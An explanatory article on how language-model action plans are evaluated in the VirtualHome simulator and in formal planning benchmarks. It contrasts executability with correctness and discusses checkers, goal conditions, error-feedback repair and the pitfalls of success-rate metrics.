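# Executable or correct: how plans written by language models are checked, and what human rankings of them show

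## What does it mean for a plan to be executable, and what does it mean for it to be correct?

An action plan is an ordered list of steps that a language model writes for carrying out a task. A language model is a program that learned to continue text from a large amount of human writing. If someone types "wash teeth", the model might return "walk to bathroom, walk to sink, find toothbrush, grab toothbrush". A robot could follow this list if other software handled the walking and grabbing. An animated character in a simulated house could also follow it, and a bad plan would do no damage there.

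Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, were among the first to ask language models for whole plans of this kind without extra training. They judged whether each plan was executable and whether it was correct. A plan is executable if the environment can parse every step and carry the steps out in order. It is correct if carrying it out would accomplish the task. A computer program can check whether a plan is executable, but Huang and colleagues asked people to judge correctness because they knew of no test they could run for it. The models they used are long out of date, but researchers still use the same simulator and still need to distinguish executable plans from correct ones.

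### VirtualHome and its programs

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulator, a set of furnished homes built in a game engine, where a character acts out household activities written as short programs. The programs are meant to include every step, even those people would consider too obvious to mention. If you tell a friend to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa, the friend will pick up the remote and sit down without being told, but a robot won't.

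Here is a program in VirtualHome's syntax for putting a glass on a table:

```
[Walk] <glass> (1)
[Grab] <glass> (1)
[Walk] <table> (1)
[PutBack] <glass> (1) <table> (1)
```

Each line has an action in square brackets, followed by the object or objects it applies to. The number after an object distinguishes it from others of its kind. A kitchen may hold three glasses, and the first two lines have to refer to the same one. If the second line had a (2), the character would walk to one glass and try to grab another. The number is only a label inside the program. In the VirtualHome documentation's example, the three glasses in the scene have the identifiers 23, 45 and 58, and the simulator matches glass (1) to one of them before the program runs.

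The simulator represents a scene as a graph. Each object is a node with fixed properties (a mug is grabbable) and changeable states (a fridge is open or closed), and the links between nodes record relations such as one object being inside another. Actions edit this graph, although some, such as watching or touching something, leave it unchanged. One version of the simulator draws the result, and another only updates the graph. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph-only version and reports that the current release has 50 apartments, about 40 types of action, 10 kinds of object state and 7 kinds of relation. Huang and colleagues used an earlier release with 42 actions and 7 scenes.

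### The tasks

The tasks come from ActivityPrograms, a dataset that Puig and colleagues collected in two stages from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the first stage, each worker received the name of a room, thought of a common activity that starts there, and wrote a short title and a description of a few sentences. In the second, workers turned the descriptions into programs by snapping blocks together in an interface adapted from Scratch, a language for teaching children to code. The researchers told them to write for a robot and to include every step that a person would fill in by common sense.

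The first stage produced 1,814 descriptions, and workers wrote programs for 1,703 of them. Some of those programs contained a free-text block, which workers could use when the interface had no block for the action they wanted. Removing those programs left 1,257. Puig and colleagues then picked a set of tasks and had workers write 1,564 more programs for them. The resulting 2,821 programs average 11.6 steps. They are unevenly spread across tasks, with 128 for watching television and 11 for folding laundry.

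Those 2,821 programs share only 292 different task names. Huang and colleagues randomly set aside 88 of the names for testing and used the other 204 as a pool of examples to show the models. They also discarded the workers' descriptions, so a model got only the name of the task.

This makes some of the 88 tasks easy to define and others nearly impossible. "Turn off TV", "Switch on lamp" and "Look at mirror" are clear, and "Get glass of milk" and "Wash teeth" are slightly less so. "Organize closet", "Decorate it", "Restock" and "Compute" are vaguer, and "Entertain" is the vaguest. One worker's program for "Entertain" has the character find some cheese, sit on the couch and drink from a wine glass. A few titles contain mistakes, such as "Try yourself off", and one is a remark about how often somebody scrubs the living room floor. Nobody corrected these titles, and they are probably a decent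 sample of what people really type into a machine.

### The two properties

Huang and colleagues define a plan as executable if it meets two conditions. First, every step must parse, which means that its syntax is right, its action is on VirtualHome's list and its object is one the simulator recognises. "Microwave the chocolate milk" fails because VirtualHome has neither that action nor that object. Second, every step must respect the common-sense constraints of the house, especially the step's preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the character can carry it out. For example, the fridge must be open before the character can take milk from it. *Schema-Guided Scene-Graph Reasoning based on Multi-Agent Large Language Model System* (2025) lists VirtualHome actions with their preconditions. The character must have walked to an object before grabbing it, opening it or switching it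 off. To put one object on another, the character must be holding the first and have walked to the second.

Correctness also requires a standard for what the task asked. A goal condition is such a standard written so that a machine can check it, and it states what must be true when the task is done. For "turn on light", *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the condition on(light). Other conditions in the paper describe a relation, such as the character being on a chair. A third kind names an action that has to occur. Petting a cat does not change the simulated cat, so the condition for that task is that the character touches it.

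Li and colleagues had to write goal conditions by hand, since the VirtualHome programs they started from came with no precise goals. The programs did come with a record of the house's final state, but such records are noisy. After a program for turning on a light, the record may show that the light is on and that the character is sitting on a chair, with nothing to indicate that the sitting is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues had no goal conditions for their 88 tasks. A goal condition is easy to write for "Turn off TV" but hard to write for "Entertain".

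The two properties can be defined exactly with notation that follows *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), which takes it from the older field of automated planning. Let $S$ be the set of states the house can be in, $s_0$ the state at the start, and $A$ the set of permitted actions on particular objects. A transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. The function is partial because $\gamma(s, a)$ is undefined if a precondition of action $a$ fails in state $s$. Let $G$ be the set of states in which the task counts as done.

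A plan is a sequence of actions $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_T \rangle$. It is executable if every state in the chain

$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

is defined. If the last state $s_T$ also lies in $G$, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call the plan valid. They require that $s_0$ lie outside $G$, so that a plan of doing nothing cannot succeed. Xu and colleagues take the same precaution in VirtualHome, shifting objects around at the start wherever a scene might already satisfy the goal.

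For example, in the task "Turn off TV", the character might start in the kitchen with the television on in the living room. Switching the television off is undefined at first because the character is not next to it. Walking to the television is defined and leads to a state $s_1$ in which the character is in front of it. Switching it off is then defined and leads to a state $s_2$, which is in $G$ because the television is off. For a task like petting the cat, $G$ has to contain whole histories of states and actions instead of final states, but the rest works the same way.

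### Why neither implies the other

Huang and colleagues distinguish executability from correctness with two extreme cases. A program that sends the character wandering around the house is highly executable but incorrect for most of the 88 tasks, with "Walk to room" as an exception. Instructions that a person writes in ordinary prose would very likely get the job done, but VirtualHome cannot run them because the wording is ambiguous and the writer may well have left out steps such as opening the fridge.

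With "Turn off TV", and the same starting state plus a lamp burning in the living room, all four combinations fit in a small table:

| Plan | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| `[Walk] <television> (1)` then `[SwitchOff] <television> (1)` | yes | yes |
| `[Walk] <sofa> (1)` then `[Sit] <sofa> (1)` | yes | no |
| "Press the off button on the remote." | no | yes |
| `[SwitchOff] <lamp> (1)` | no | no |

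The sofa plan runs but leaves the television on. The lamp plan fails because the character is still in the kitchen, and it would not have turned off the television from the living room either. The sentence about the remote cannot be parsed because it is not in VirtualHome's syntax. The line `[SwitchOff] <television> (1)` belongs beside it in the table. It parses but lacks the walk, which most readers would supply without noticing that it was missing.

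In planning theory, though, that third row cannot exist, because a valid plan is by definition executable. If $\gamma$ is undefined at some step, there is no final state to compare with $G$. People who read a plan instead picture a sensible person following the instruction in an ordinary house, and ask whether the television ends up off. In effect, they replace $\gamma$ with a more permissive transition function that fills in the search for the remote, and check whether it leads into $G$. Huang and colleagues invited this reading when they asked people whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario".

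So "correct", as people apply it to plans, is a looser property than "valid". Because it is looser, a plan can be correct without being executable, and a reader's verdict depends partly on how much they are willing to fill in. Two careful readers could differ over that without either making a mistake.

### Reading a success rate

The term "success rate" covers several different counts. In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) report two of them for VirtualHome. Execution success rate is the share of plans that run to the end with no invalid action, missing object or violated precondition, and task success rate is the share that reach the goal. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, using the names "trajectory feasibility" and "goal satisfaction". *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reports a single figure, which counts a plan only if every line parses,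 every precondition holds and the goal condition is true at the end.

A plan for fetching milk that is right except that it never opens the fridge fails on execution and on the strict combined count, but a person reading it might well judge it correct. When a plan must run to the end to count as a success, the task success rate cannot exceed the execution rate, and the gap between them is the share of plans that ran to the end but did the wrong thing. A correctness rate based on human judgments can exceed the execution rate, because readers can judge a plan correct even if it doesn't run.

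Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also criticize scores that measure only the outcome. Such scores don't distinguish a run that failed because of a single unmet precondition from one that never came near the goal. A check of only the final state also counts a run as a success if it reached the goal through a step that the rules forbid.

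## How does a program check that a plan can be executed?

A checker runs the plan on a copy of the scene graph and stops at the first step that fails. It needs a starting scene and a list of permitted actions with their preconditions and effects. It does not need to know what the plan is for. In outline:

```
check(plan, scene):
    for each line of the plan:
        if the line does not parse: return FAIL
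    for each way of matching the plan's objects to the scene's:
        state = copy of scene
        for each step of the plan:
            if a precondition of the step is false in state:
                go on to the next matching
            state = state with the step's effects applied
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The first loop checks syntax. Each line must name a permitted action and known objects, and it must give the action the right number of objects. For example, `[PutBack] <glass> (1)` fails because it doesn't name an object to put the glass on. Embodied Agent Eval's *Action Sequencing*, the documentation for the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, counts such mistakes separately from those that show up only when the plan runs, such as a missing step or two steps in the wrong order.

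### Matching objects and running the steps

The checker then has to decide which objects in the scene the plan refers to, and a poor choice can make a good plan fail. If a plan says to switch on a computer and type on a keyboard, the character should use the keyboard next to that computer and not one in another room. The simulator that Puig and colleagues built lays out the possible choices as a tree, including where the character stands and which hand it uses, and searches the tree by backtracking. It follows one set of choices until a step fails, goes back to the latest choice that still has an untried alternative, and continues from there. It stops as soon as some set of choices gets through the last step. (The pseudocode starts from the beginning for each matching, which is slower but gives the same answer.)

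This search is the only part of the check that can become slow. If a plan names $k$ objects and the scene holds $m$ candidates for each, there are $m^k$ possible matchings. For example, three objects with four candidates each give 64. Most steps have only a few candidates, though, and Puig and colleagues report that their search takes a few seconds on average.

Once every object has its match, the program checks the plan in a single pass. For each step, it looks up a few facts (is the character next to the fridge, and is the fridge closed?) and makes a few edits to the graph. If no action has more than $c$ preconditions and effects, a plan of $T$ steps takes at most about $cT$ operations. Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Huang and colleagues counted 47,522 permitted steps in VirtualHome, which makes about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-step plans.

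The result also depends on the starting scene. Puig and colleagues' simulator adds any object that a plan mentions and the house lacks. According to VirtualHome's documentation, a set of rules is also used to infer the starting conditions each human-written plan needs, and the simulator sets up the house to match. For example, if a plan begins with opening the fridge, the fridge starts out closed. Adjusting the house this way is fair to people who wrote their plans without seeing it, but it makes the check more lenient.

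### An example: putting away groceries

Raman, Cohen and colleagues, in *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (2022), show a four-step plan for the task "Put away groceries", which they obtained with Huang and colleagues' method. Suppose that the character starts on its feet and the fridge starts closed. The check then goes like this:

| Step | Main preconditions | Result |
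|---|---|---|
| Walk to kitchen | character is standing | character is in the kitchen |
| Walk to fridge | character is standing | character is next to the fridge |
| Open fridge | character is next to the fridge; fridge is closed | fridge is open |
| Put groceries in fridge | character is next to the fridge; character is holding the groceries | fails |

The character never picked up the groceries. Three of the four steps worked, but the plan as a whole is not executable.

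This was the most common kind of failure. Raman and colleagues sorted VirtualHome's error messages into ten types and tallied them for four language models. On average, 34.8% of the errors occurred because the character was not holding the object it was supposed to use. These errors, together with characters standing too far away and plans with no steps, made up at least half of each model's errors. Li and colleagues give another typical case, in which the character sits down and the plan omits the step of standing up before it does anything else.

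Some of the rules treat steps as errors even though they would not stop a person following the plan. In VirtualHome, it is an error to open a door that is already open, because the action changes nothing, or to watch television without first turning to face it.

### Mapping free text onto permitted steps

Since the check is automatic, researchers could use it to train a model to write plans as well as to grade the plans. Puig and colleagues did so in 2018, when they trained a small network to turn descriptions of activities into programs. In the last stage of training, the reward for each program was its similarity to a reference plan, plus 0.1 if the program ran. Adding the 0.1 raised the share of executable programs from 35.5% to 39.8% on a set of synthetic activities.

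Huang and colleagues did not train their models. In their first results, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, wrote executable plans only 7.79% of the time. Wording caused many of the failures. The model might write "I first walk to the bedroom" instead of VirtualHome's "walk to bedroom", or "open TV" instead of "switch on TV".

Their remedy was to replace each step with the closest permitted one. They listed all 47,522 combinations of an action with objects it can take, and used a second, smaller language model to convert each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same with each phrase that the planning model wrote. If a phrase $p$ has the vector $u$ and a permitted step $e$ has the vector $v$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

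$$\mathrm{sim}(p, e) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The method does this one step at a time. The planning model proposes several phrases for the next step, and the program picks the permitted step with the highest value of

$$\max_{p} \left[ \mathrm{sim}(p, e) + \beta \, L(p) \right]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the average log-probability that the planning model assigns to the words of the phrase. It is never above zero, and is closer to zero for phrases with higher probability under the model. The weight $\beta$ sets how much $L(p)$ counts toward the score. With $\beta$ at 0.3, for instance, a phrase with similarity 0.80 and log-probability −0.5 scores 0.65, which is higher than the 0.45 scored by a phrase with similarity 0.90 and log-probability −1.5.

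The program then adds the highest-scoring step to the prompt, so the model continues from an action VirtualHome accepts. The program ends the plan if the best score is below a threshold, or if more than half of the proposed phrases are empty. Huang and colleagues also replaced the fixed worked example in the prompt with one chosen for each new task. They picked the task from their pool with the most similar name, such as "Shave" for "Apply lotion".

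With all of this, GPT-3 reached 73.05%. Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on computer code, went from 18.07% to 78.57%. Huang and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Codex 12B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.57% | 73.05% |
| Without mapping to permitted steps | 31.49% | 36.04% |
| Without choosing a similar example | 50.86% | 60.82% |
| Without correcting the prompt at each step | 55.19% | 40.10% |

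Mapping contributes the most to the gain, but GPT-3 still scored 36.04% without it, far above the original 7.79%. The most likely reason is the better example. GPT-3 lost 33 points when the prompt wasn't corrected as the plan grew.

It isn't safe to conclude much from Codex's lead over GPT-3, because the lead depends on the similarity model. Codex is ahead with the model that Huang and colleagues mainly used, but GPT-3 is ahead with a smaller one, at 77.60% against 73.21%.

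Every mapped step parses, because it comes from the list of permitted steps. The plans that still failed must therefore have broken a precondition, called for something the scene lacked, or come out empty. Mapping can't prevent these failures, because the planning model is given no information about the house and the formula has no term for whether the character is holding the groceries.

### Feeding errors back to the model

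When a step fails, VirtualHome returns an error message giving the reason. Raman and colleagues added that reason to the prompt and asked the model for a better step. In the groceries example, they added "I don't have the food" and the opening words "A correct step would be to". The model then had the character walk to the groceries and grab them. The next step was to put the groceries in a "folder", which the simulator rejected. After a second error message, the character walked to the pantry and put them there. The repaired plan runs from start to finish, although it leaves the fridge open.

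On the same 88 tasks, 98.86% of plans repaired in this way were executable, compared with 78.35% when Raman and colleagues ran the earlier method themselves. Most of that gain did not depend on explaining the error. With only a notice that the step had failed, 96.27% of plans were executable. A version that gave no message and tried the next-best permitted steps in order until one worked reached 96.59%, but it needed about four extra attempts per plan, compared with 0.29 for the version with explanations.

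*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that the messages are more valuable than they first appeared. On 100 tasks in seven scenes, going down the list gave 76.43% executability, compared with 97.57% for a bare failure notice and 98.29% for an explanation. Asking the model again seems to help a good deal, and explaining the failure seems to add only a little. The group also tried the method on a real one-armed robot, with six tasks in two settings. With explanations, every plan was executable, compared with about 42% for Huang and colleagues' method.

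*CAPE* also includes a version of SayCan, a robot planner that applies the check before choosing each step. SayCan scores every available action by the probability the language model assigns it and whether the robot can do it now, then takes the highest-scoring one. With a perfect test of preconditions, it can't choose a step that fails, and it scored 100%. But scoring every action takes a lot of computation. VirtualHome has more than 50,000 pairs of actions and objects, so Raman and colleagues had to cut the candidates to at most 1,500 per step. They give SayCan's complexity as $O(|s|^n)$ for $|s|$ actions and $n$ steps, but this looks like a mistake, since scoring $|s|$ actions at each of $n$ steps takes $n|s|$ evaluations. That is still far more than repairing only the steps that fail.

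It is debatable whether a planner should get this kind of error feedback. Huang and colleagues allowed themselves one plan per task, on the grounds that repeated trial and error would give the planner privileged information about the environment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues object because, in a deployed system, an action with an unmet precondition could be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. In their tests of agents that act one step at a time, such an action ends the run, while a badly formed command only returns an error because the environment can reject it without harm. Error feedback is therefore easiest to defend where the robot can test a precondition before it moves.

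### Searching for a plan that runs

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Qian Huang and colleagues, 2022) went further and required a plan to be executable before anyone sees it. (The earlier method is Wenlong Huang's.) The Parsel system writes programs in pieces. A language model first breaks a task into short descriptions of functions, the separate parts of a program. A code model then writes several versions of each function, and Parsel tries combinations until one meets the stated constraints.

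In ordinary programming, a constraint might be that a function returns 8 when given 3. For household tasks, the finished program prints an action plan in plain English, and simple text rules translate the plan into the syntax of the VirtualHome simulator. Parsel accepts the plan if the simulator can run it.

This works because checking a program takes much less compute than writing one. If a program has four functions and the model writes eight versions of each, those 32 functions combine into $8^4 = 4{,}096$ programs. Parsel can test many of these without running the model again. Zelikman and colleagues had Codex write eight Parsel programs for each of the 88 tasks, and found at least one executable plan for every task.

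### What raises the score

A perfect score means less for Parsel than for a method that had no access to the check. Suppose a model's plans run 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one runs is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%, even though the model is no better at planning. Zelikman and colleagues attribute their higher rate to having built the check into the search, and they consider that rate less informative than human evaluation.

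Even the scores that Huang and colleagues report involve some selection. They tried various settings for each method and reported the run with the highest sum of executability and similarity to reference plans, after scaling both by human scores. This selects much less strongly than searching for a plan that passes, but it still favours settings that do well on the executability check.

Short plans have an advantage too. If each step has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, a five-step plan runs 77% of the time and a ten-step plan 60%. Puig and colleagues noticed the extreme case, which is that an empty program always runs. Huang and colleagues therefore reported the average length of the plans:

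| Source of plans | Executable | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.40% | 4.2 |
| Codex 12B | 18.07% | 7.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.79% | 9.7 |
| Codex 12B, mapped | 78.57% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3 175B, mapped | 73.05% | 7.4 |
| People | 100.00% | 9.7 |

The Codex rows are good evidence that mapping does more than shorten plans, because the score rose by 60 points while the length hardly changed. The GPT-3 results are weaker evidence because its plans lost more than two steps on average. Some stopped early because VirtualHome had nothing close enough to the next step. In Raman and colleagues' first study, the version with the highest executability also wrote the shortest plans, at 4.1 steps against 6.7 for the earlier method. Shorter plans don't explain the result in *CAPE*, where the repaired plans were longer than those of the earlier method and still ran far more often.

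A model can score high on executability without planning well. In the table, GPT-2 scored five times as high as GPT-3, a much larger and newer model, but Huang and colleagues found that most of the executable plans from small models ignored the task and repeated the example in the prompt. These copies ran because the example, which a person had written, was itself executable. Earlier, Puig and colleagues answered each request with a program picked at random from their training set, and 100% of the answers were executable, compared with 39.8% from their best trained network.

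### Differences between checkers

Executability scores from different studies are hard to compare even when all the studies use VirtualHome. In 2018 Puig and colleagues could not report executability for human-written plans, because their simulator animated only 12 actions and most of the plans needed others. Huang and colleagues used plans from the same collection with a later simulator that had 42 actions, and scored them as 100% executable. An empty plan is also executable by Puig and colleagues' reasoning, but Raman and colleagues list it as one of ten types of error.

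Zelikman and colleagues wanted to use Huang and colleagues' measure but reported that its code was unavailable, so they wrote their own checker from example code published by VirtualHome's developers. Huang and colleagues describe their public repository as demo code for generating plans. Raman and colleagues did get access to the codebase, and thank Wenlong Huang for it.

The Parsel paper then compared its result of 88 tasks out of 88 with 86 for the earlier method. The 86 can't be on the measure that Huang and colleagues reported, since 86 out of 88 is 97.7% and their best method scored 78.57%. It probably counts the tasks for which the method produced some executable plan, whereas 78.57% is an average over all tasks and all seven scenes. A plan that runs in five scenes and fails in two would count fully on the first measure and only in part on the second. Either way, a difference of two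 tasks, obtained with a new checker and a search that uses it to select plans, is no evidence that Parsel plans better.

Checkers also differ in whether they score whole plans or individual steps. In *CAPE*, 72.52% of the plans from Huang and colleagues' method ran in full. The method scored 87.72% on partial executability, which lets the checker skip steps that fail and count the rest. Embodied Agent Eval's documentation defines its execution success rate in one place as a share of actions and in another as the success rate of whole sequences, so readers need to check which definition applies.

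On Li and colleagues' benchmark, Mistral Large produced executable plans for 83.6% of VirtualHome tasks in 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview for 78.4%. In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested two small models, each with 7 billion parameters, on the benchmark's 338 VirtualHome tasks, and the models scored 17.70% and 37.40%. Drawing five plans per task, discarding the malformed ones and taking a vote among the rest raised the scores to 34.10% and 42.30%. All these scores are below the 98.86% that Raman and colleagues reached in 2022 with a much older model, but that model could try again whenever a step failed.

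## Why does the same check not show that the plan does the task?

Turning the executability checker into a correctness checker would take one more condition. Where the outline in the previous section has `return PASS`, the new version would have

```
if the goal is true in state: return PASS
```

and everything else would stay the same. The trouble is finding something to put in place of "the goal". VirtualHome's developers wrote down what each action needs and what it changes, and those rules cover every plan for every task. The name "Wash teeth" comes with no statement of what must be true afterwards. One plan that GPT-3 produced for it with Huang and colleagues' method ends with the tap running and a toothbrush in the character's hand. Stopping there breaks none of the simulator's rules.

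Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of an automatic test to the tasks being open-ended and having many solutions. Zelikman and colleagues mention only the many solutions, which turn out to be the smaller obstacle.

### Many ways to do one task

People write different programs for the same activity. Puig and colleagues measured how much these programs differ using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that two programs contain in the same order. They averaged the length of the LCS over all pairs of programs for an activity, and also computed a normalised version by dividing the length for each pair by the length of the longer program.

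| Activity | Programs | Average LCS (steps) | Average normalised LCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch TV | 128 | 3.65 | 0.40 |
| Make coffee | 69 | 4.56 | 0.26 |
| Fold laundry | 11 | 1.29 | 0.08 |
| Clean | 42 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

On average, two programs for cleaning have less than one step in common. Programs for coffee share more steps than programs for television, but they must also be longer, because the shared steps make up a smaller fraction of each program. The laundry figure is the least reliable, since 11 programs give only 55 pairs, compared with 8,128 for television.

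Some of this variety is probably wording, such as "sofa" in one program and "couch" in another. Some of it comes from the task name, since "Clean" doesn't specify what to clean. But people also use different methods. Here are two plans for making coffee, both built from actions on VirtualHome's list. They assume that the coffee maker and the kettle are plugged in and full of water, and that the house has all the objects the plans use.

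| Step | With a coffee maker | With a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk to kitchen | walk to kitchen |
| 2 | walk to ground coffee | walk to kettle |
| 3 | grab ground coffee | switch on kettle |
| 4 | walk to coffee maker | walk to instant coffee |
| 5 | pour ground coffee into coffee maker | grab instant coffee |
| 6 | switch on coffee maker | walk to cup |
| 7 | walk to coffee pot | pour instant coffee into cup |
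| 8 | grab coffee pot | walk to kettle |
| 9 | walk to cup | grab kettle |
| 10 | pour coffee pot into cup | walk to cup |
| 11 | | pour kettle into cup |

Their longest common subsequence is "walk to kitchen, walk to cup", two steps out of eleven. That is 0.18, even lower than the average for coffee.

This variety makes it hard to grade a plan by its similarity to a reference plan, but it is much less of a problem for a test of the result. A program that checked only whether there was coffee in the cup would pass both plans, along with any third method that nobody had thought of. So the number of valid plans doesn't by itself explain why there was no test.

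### What the task name leaves open

Vague goals are a more serious obstacle. Even for "Watch TV", which sounds clear, somebody has to decide what counts as success. Puig and colleagues' example program has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down and watch. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024), which trains language models to act in VirtualHome, also has a task of watching TV, but the character succeeds only if it is sitting on the sofa with the television on and has chips and milk on the coffee table or in its hands. The five-step program would fail that test because it doesn't include the snacks, which are a reasonable requirement but not one stated in "Watch TV".

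"Pick up toys" is worse because it has two ordinary meanings. It can mean lifting a toy, in which case a plan can stop once the character has grabbed one, or tidying, in which case somebody has to decide where the toys go. The person who wrote the VirtualHome program had the character put three toys in a filing cabinet. GPT-3's mapped plan was to find a toy, turn to it, point at it and wash it, which fits neither meaning.

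The final state from running a person's program can serve as the goal only if the program is a good one. For "Change sheets and pillow cases", one person had the character find a pillow, turn to it, look at it and grab it, so the goal would be to hold a pillow.

### Goals that leave no trace

Some tasks have a clear enough meaning but change nothing that the simulator records. *TaskGround* (2026), a system that infers goals from household requests, writes VirtualHome goals with a short list of conditions, none of which describes someone relaxing. An object can be open, closed, clean, on, off, plugged in or unplugged, and it can be on or inside another object.

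The dataset includes the task "Relax on sofa." In one person's program, the character sits on the sofa and watches television. In another, the character sits on a couch and finds a pillow. A researcher could require the character to be on the sofa at the end, but then any plan in which the character sits down on it at the last step would pass, whatever the earlier steps were.

Requiring an action, as with petting the cat, solves part of this problem. Xu and colleagues instruct their models to add an action, such as WATCH for "Watch TV" or WASH for "Wash clothes", when states and relations can't fully describe the goal. This helps when the task more or less names an action, but VirtualHome has no action for relaxing, although it has actions for sitting, lying down and sleeping.

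Making coffee raises a similar problem because *TaskGround*'s list has no condition for "brewed". Someone limited to that list might use "the coffee maker is on" as the test instead. That test would fail the kettle plan and pass a plan that switches on an empty coffee maker.

Other tasks require a condition to hold over a period of time. Two of the 88 test tasks are "Keep cats out of room" and "Keep cats inside while door is open". A final state with no cat in the room does not show that the cat stayed out the whole time. A program could check every state along the way, but the result would mean little unless the simulated cat could move by itself.

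### Starting states and missing actions

Huang and colleagues considered testing results automatically by running the model's plan and a person's plan and comparing the state of the house afterwards. Both plans would have to start from the same state, though, and they thought it inappropriate to fix one starting state for many open-ended tasks. Ordering pizza, a task they discuss elsewhere in the paper, shows how the assumed starting states can differ. A language model may assume that the character is already at a computer and start by searching for a pizza shop. A person writing for VirtualHome would first have the character walk to the computer and switch it on.

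Starting both coffee plans in the same kitchen would not have been enough, because one leaves the coffee maker on and the other leaves the kettle on. The comparison has to ignore those differences but still check that there is coffee in the cup. Knowing which differences to ignore amounts to having a goal condition.

The pizza example also shows that the simulator may lack the actions a task needs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the closest VirtualHome program is to walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard, but this does not order a pizza. "Paint ceiling" and "Draw picture" are also among the 88 tasks, although the simulator has no action for painting or drawing. Defining success carefully can't fix this. If the goal is a painted ceiling, every executable plan fails. If the goal is something weaker, such as holding a paintbrush near the ceiling, a plan can pass without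 doing the task. The only real fix is to add the missing action and its effects to the simulator.

### When someone has written the goal

For decades, researchers in automated planning have had programs that check whether a plan is correct. They usually describe problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the actions and their preconditions and effects, and another for the objects, the initial state and the goal.

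*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the field's standard program for checking plans. The program runs the plan step by step, as the executability check does, and then tests whether the final state satisfies the goal. A plan that passes both tests is valid. Its developers built VAL for the third International Planning Competition, where it validated several thousand plans.

The extra cost of the goal test is tiny. If the goal is a list of $g$ conditions, testing it adds at most $g$ look-ups to the $cT$ operations that the executability check already needs, for a total of about

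$$cT + g.$$

For a household goal, $g$ might be one or two.

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) brought this method to language models. They argued that common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or just retrieving what it has read, and they wanted an evaluation free of subjective judgment. Their benchmark presents each problem in English, translates the model's answer back into formal actions and checks it with a validator.

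One of their examples shows that the validator can accept a plan that differs from the reference plan. A red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The reference plan has four steps: take the yellow block off the orange one, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4's plan has six steps because it first moves the red block to the table, which is unnecessary. The plans end in different states, with the red block on the blue one in the reference plan and on the table in GPT-4's. The validator passed GPT-4's plan because the orange block ended up on the red one.

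Validators also work on plans too long for anyone to read carefully. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, including block problems with up to 477 blocks, and ran every plan through VAL. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner tested. GPT-3.5 had solved none. With VAL, the researchers could measure this large improvement without asking anyone whether a plan looked right.

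### Measuring the two properties separately

When the goal is formal, a program can also report executability and success separately. Sukai Huang (not Wenlong Huang of the household study), Lipovetzky and Cohn did this for a model with 7 billion parameters in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024). They extended PlanBench to eight domains and trained the model on 4,000 problems from each, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They then tested it on problems that needed 17 to 32 actions and on two domains it had never seen.

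Sukai Huang and colleagues measured executability and validity. To exclude empty plans, they counted only plans with more than three actions as executable. They also added a measure they call goal satisfiability, for which the program applies the effects of every action, whether or not its preconditions hold, and then checks whether the goal is met. A very lenient reader would judge a plan in a similar way, ignoring missing steps and considering only where the plan would end up.

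| Version of the model | Test problems | Executable | Reaches goal if preconditions are ignored | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | longer plans | 42.3% | 64.5% | 34.8% |
| Basic | new domains | 20.1% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Writes out preconditions and effects | new domains | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Further trained by reinforcement learning | longer plans | 51.3% | 73.5% | 41.5% |
| Further trained by reinforcement learning | new domains | 23.0% | 53.5% | 12.5% |

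The third row shows the same failure as the wandering character in the household study. In the new domains, every plan ran but none reached the goal. The researchers had trained this version to write out each action's preconditions and effects as it planned, and had shuffled the order of the descriptions it learned from. Most of the basic version's plans would have reached the goal if the preconditions hadn't mattered, but only a fifth of them ran, and none of those reached the goal.

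So executability can be a poor guide to correctness even in a small, fully specified world, though how poor depends on the model and the problems. On the longer problems, only 7.5% of the basic model's plans ran but missed the goal. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) found a similarly small gap on easy problems about arranging software services into workflows. On the solvable problems, the best model wrote executable plans 91% of the time and valid ones 85% of the time, so the first figure alone would not have been badly misleading.

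### Where checking is hard even with a written goal

Computation is sometimes the obstacle, such as when a plan has to be the best possible. Kang counted a plan as optimal if no shorter plan would solve the problem, and the same model produced an optimal plan 69% of the time. To measure this, he needed a planner that could solve each problem and give the length of the shortest plan, which a validator that only runs plans can't do.

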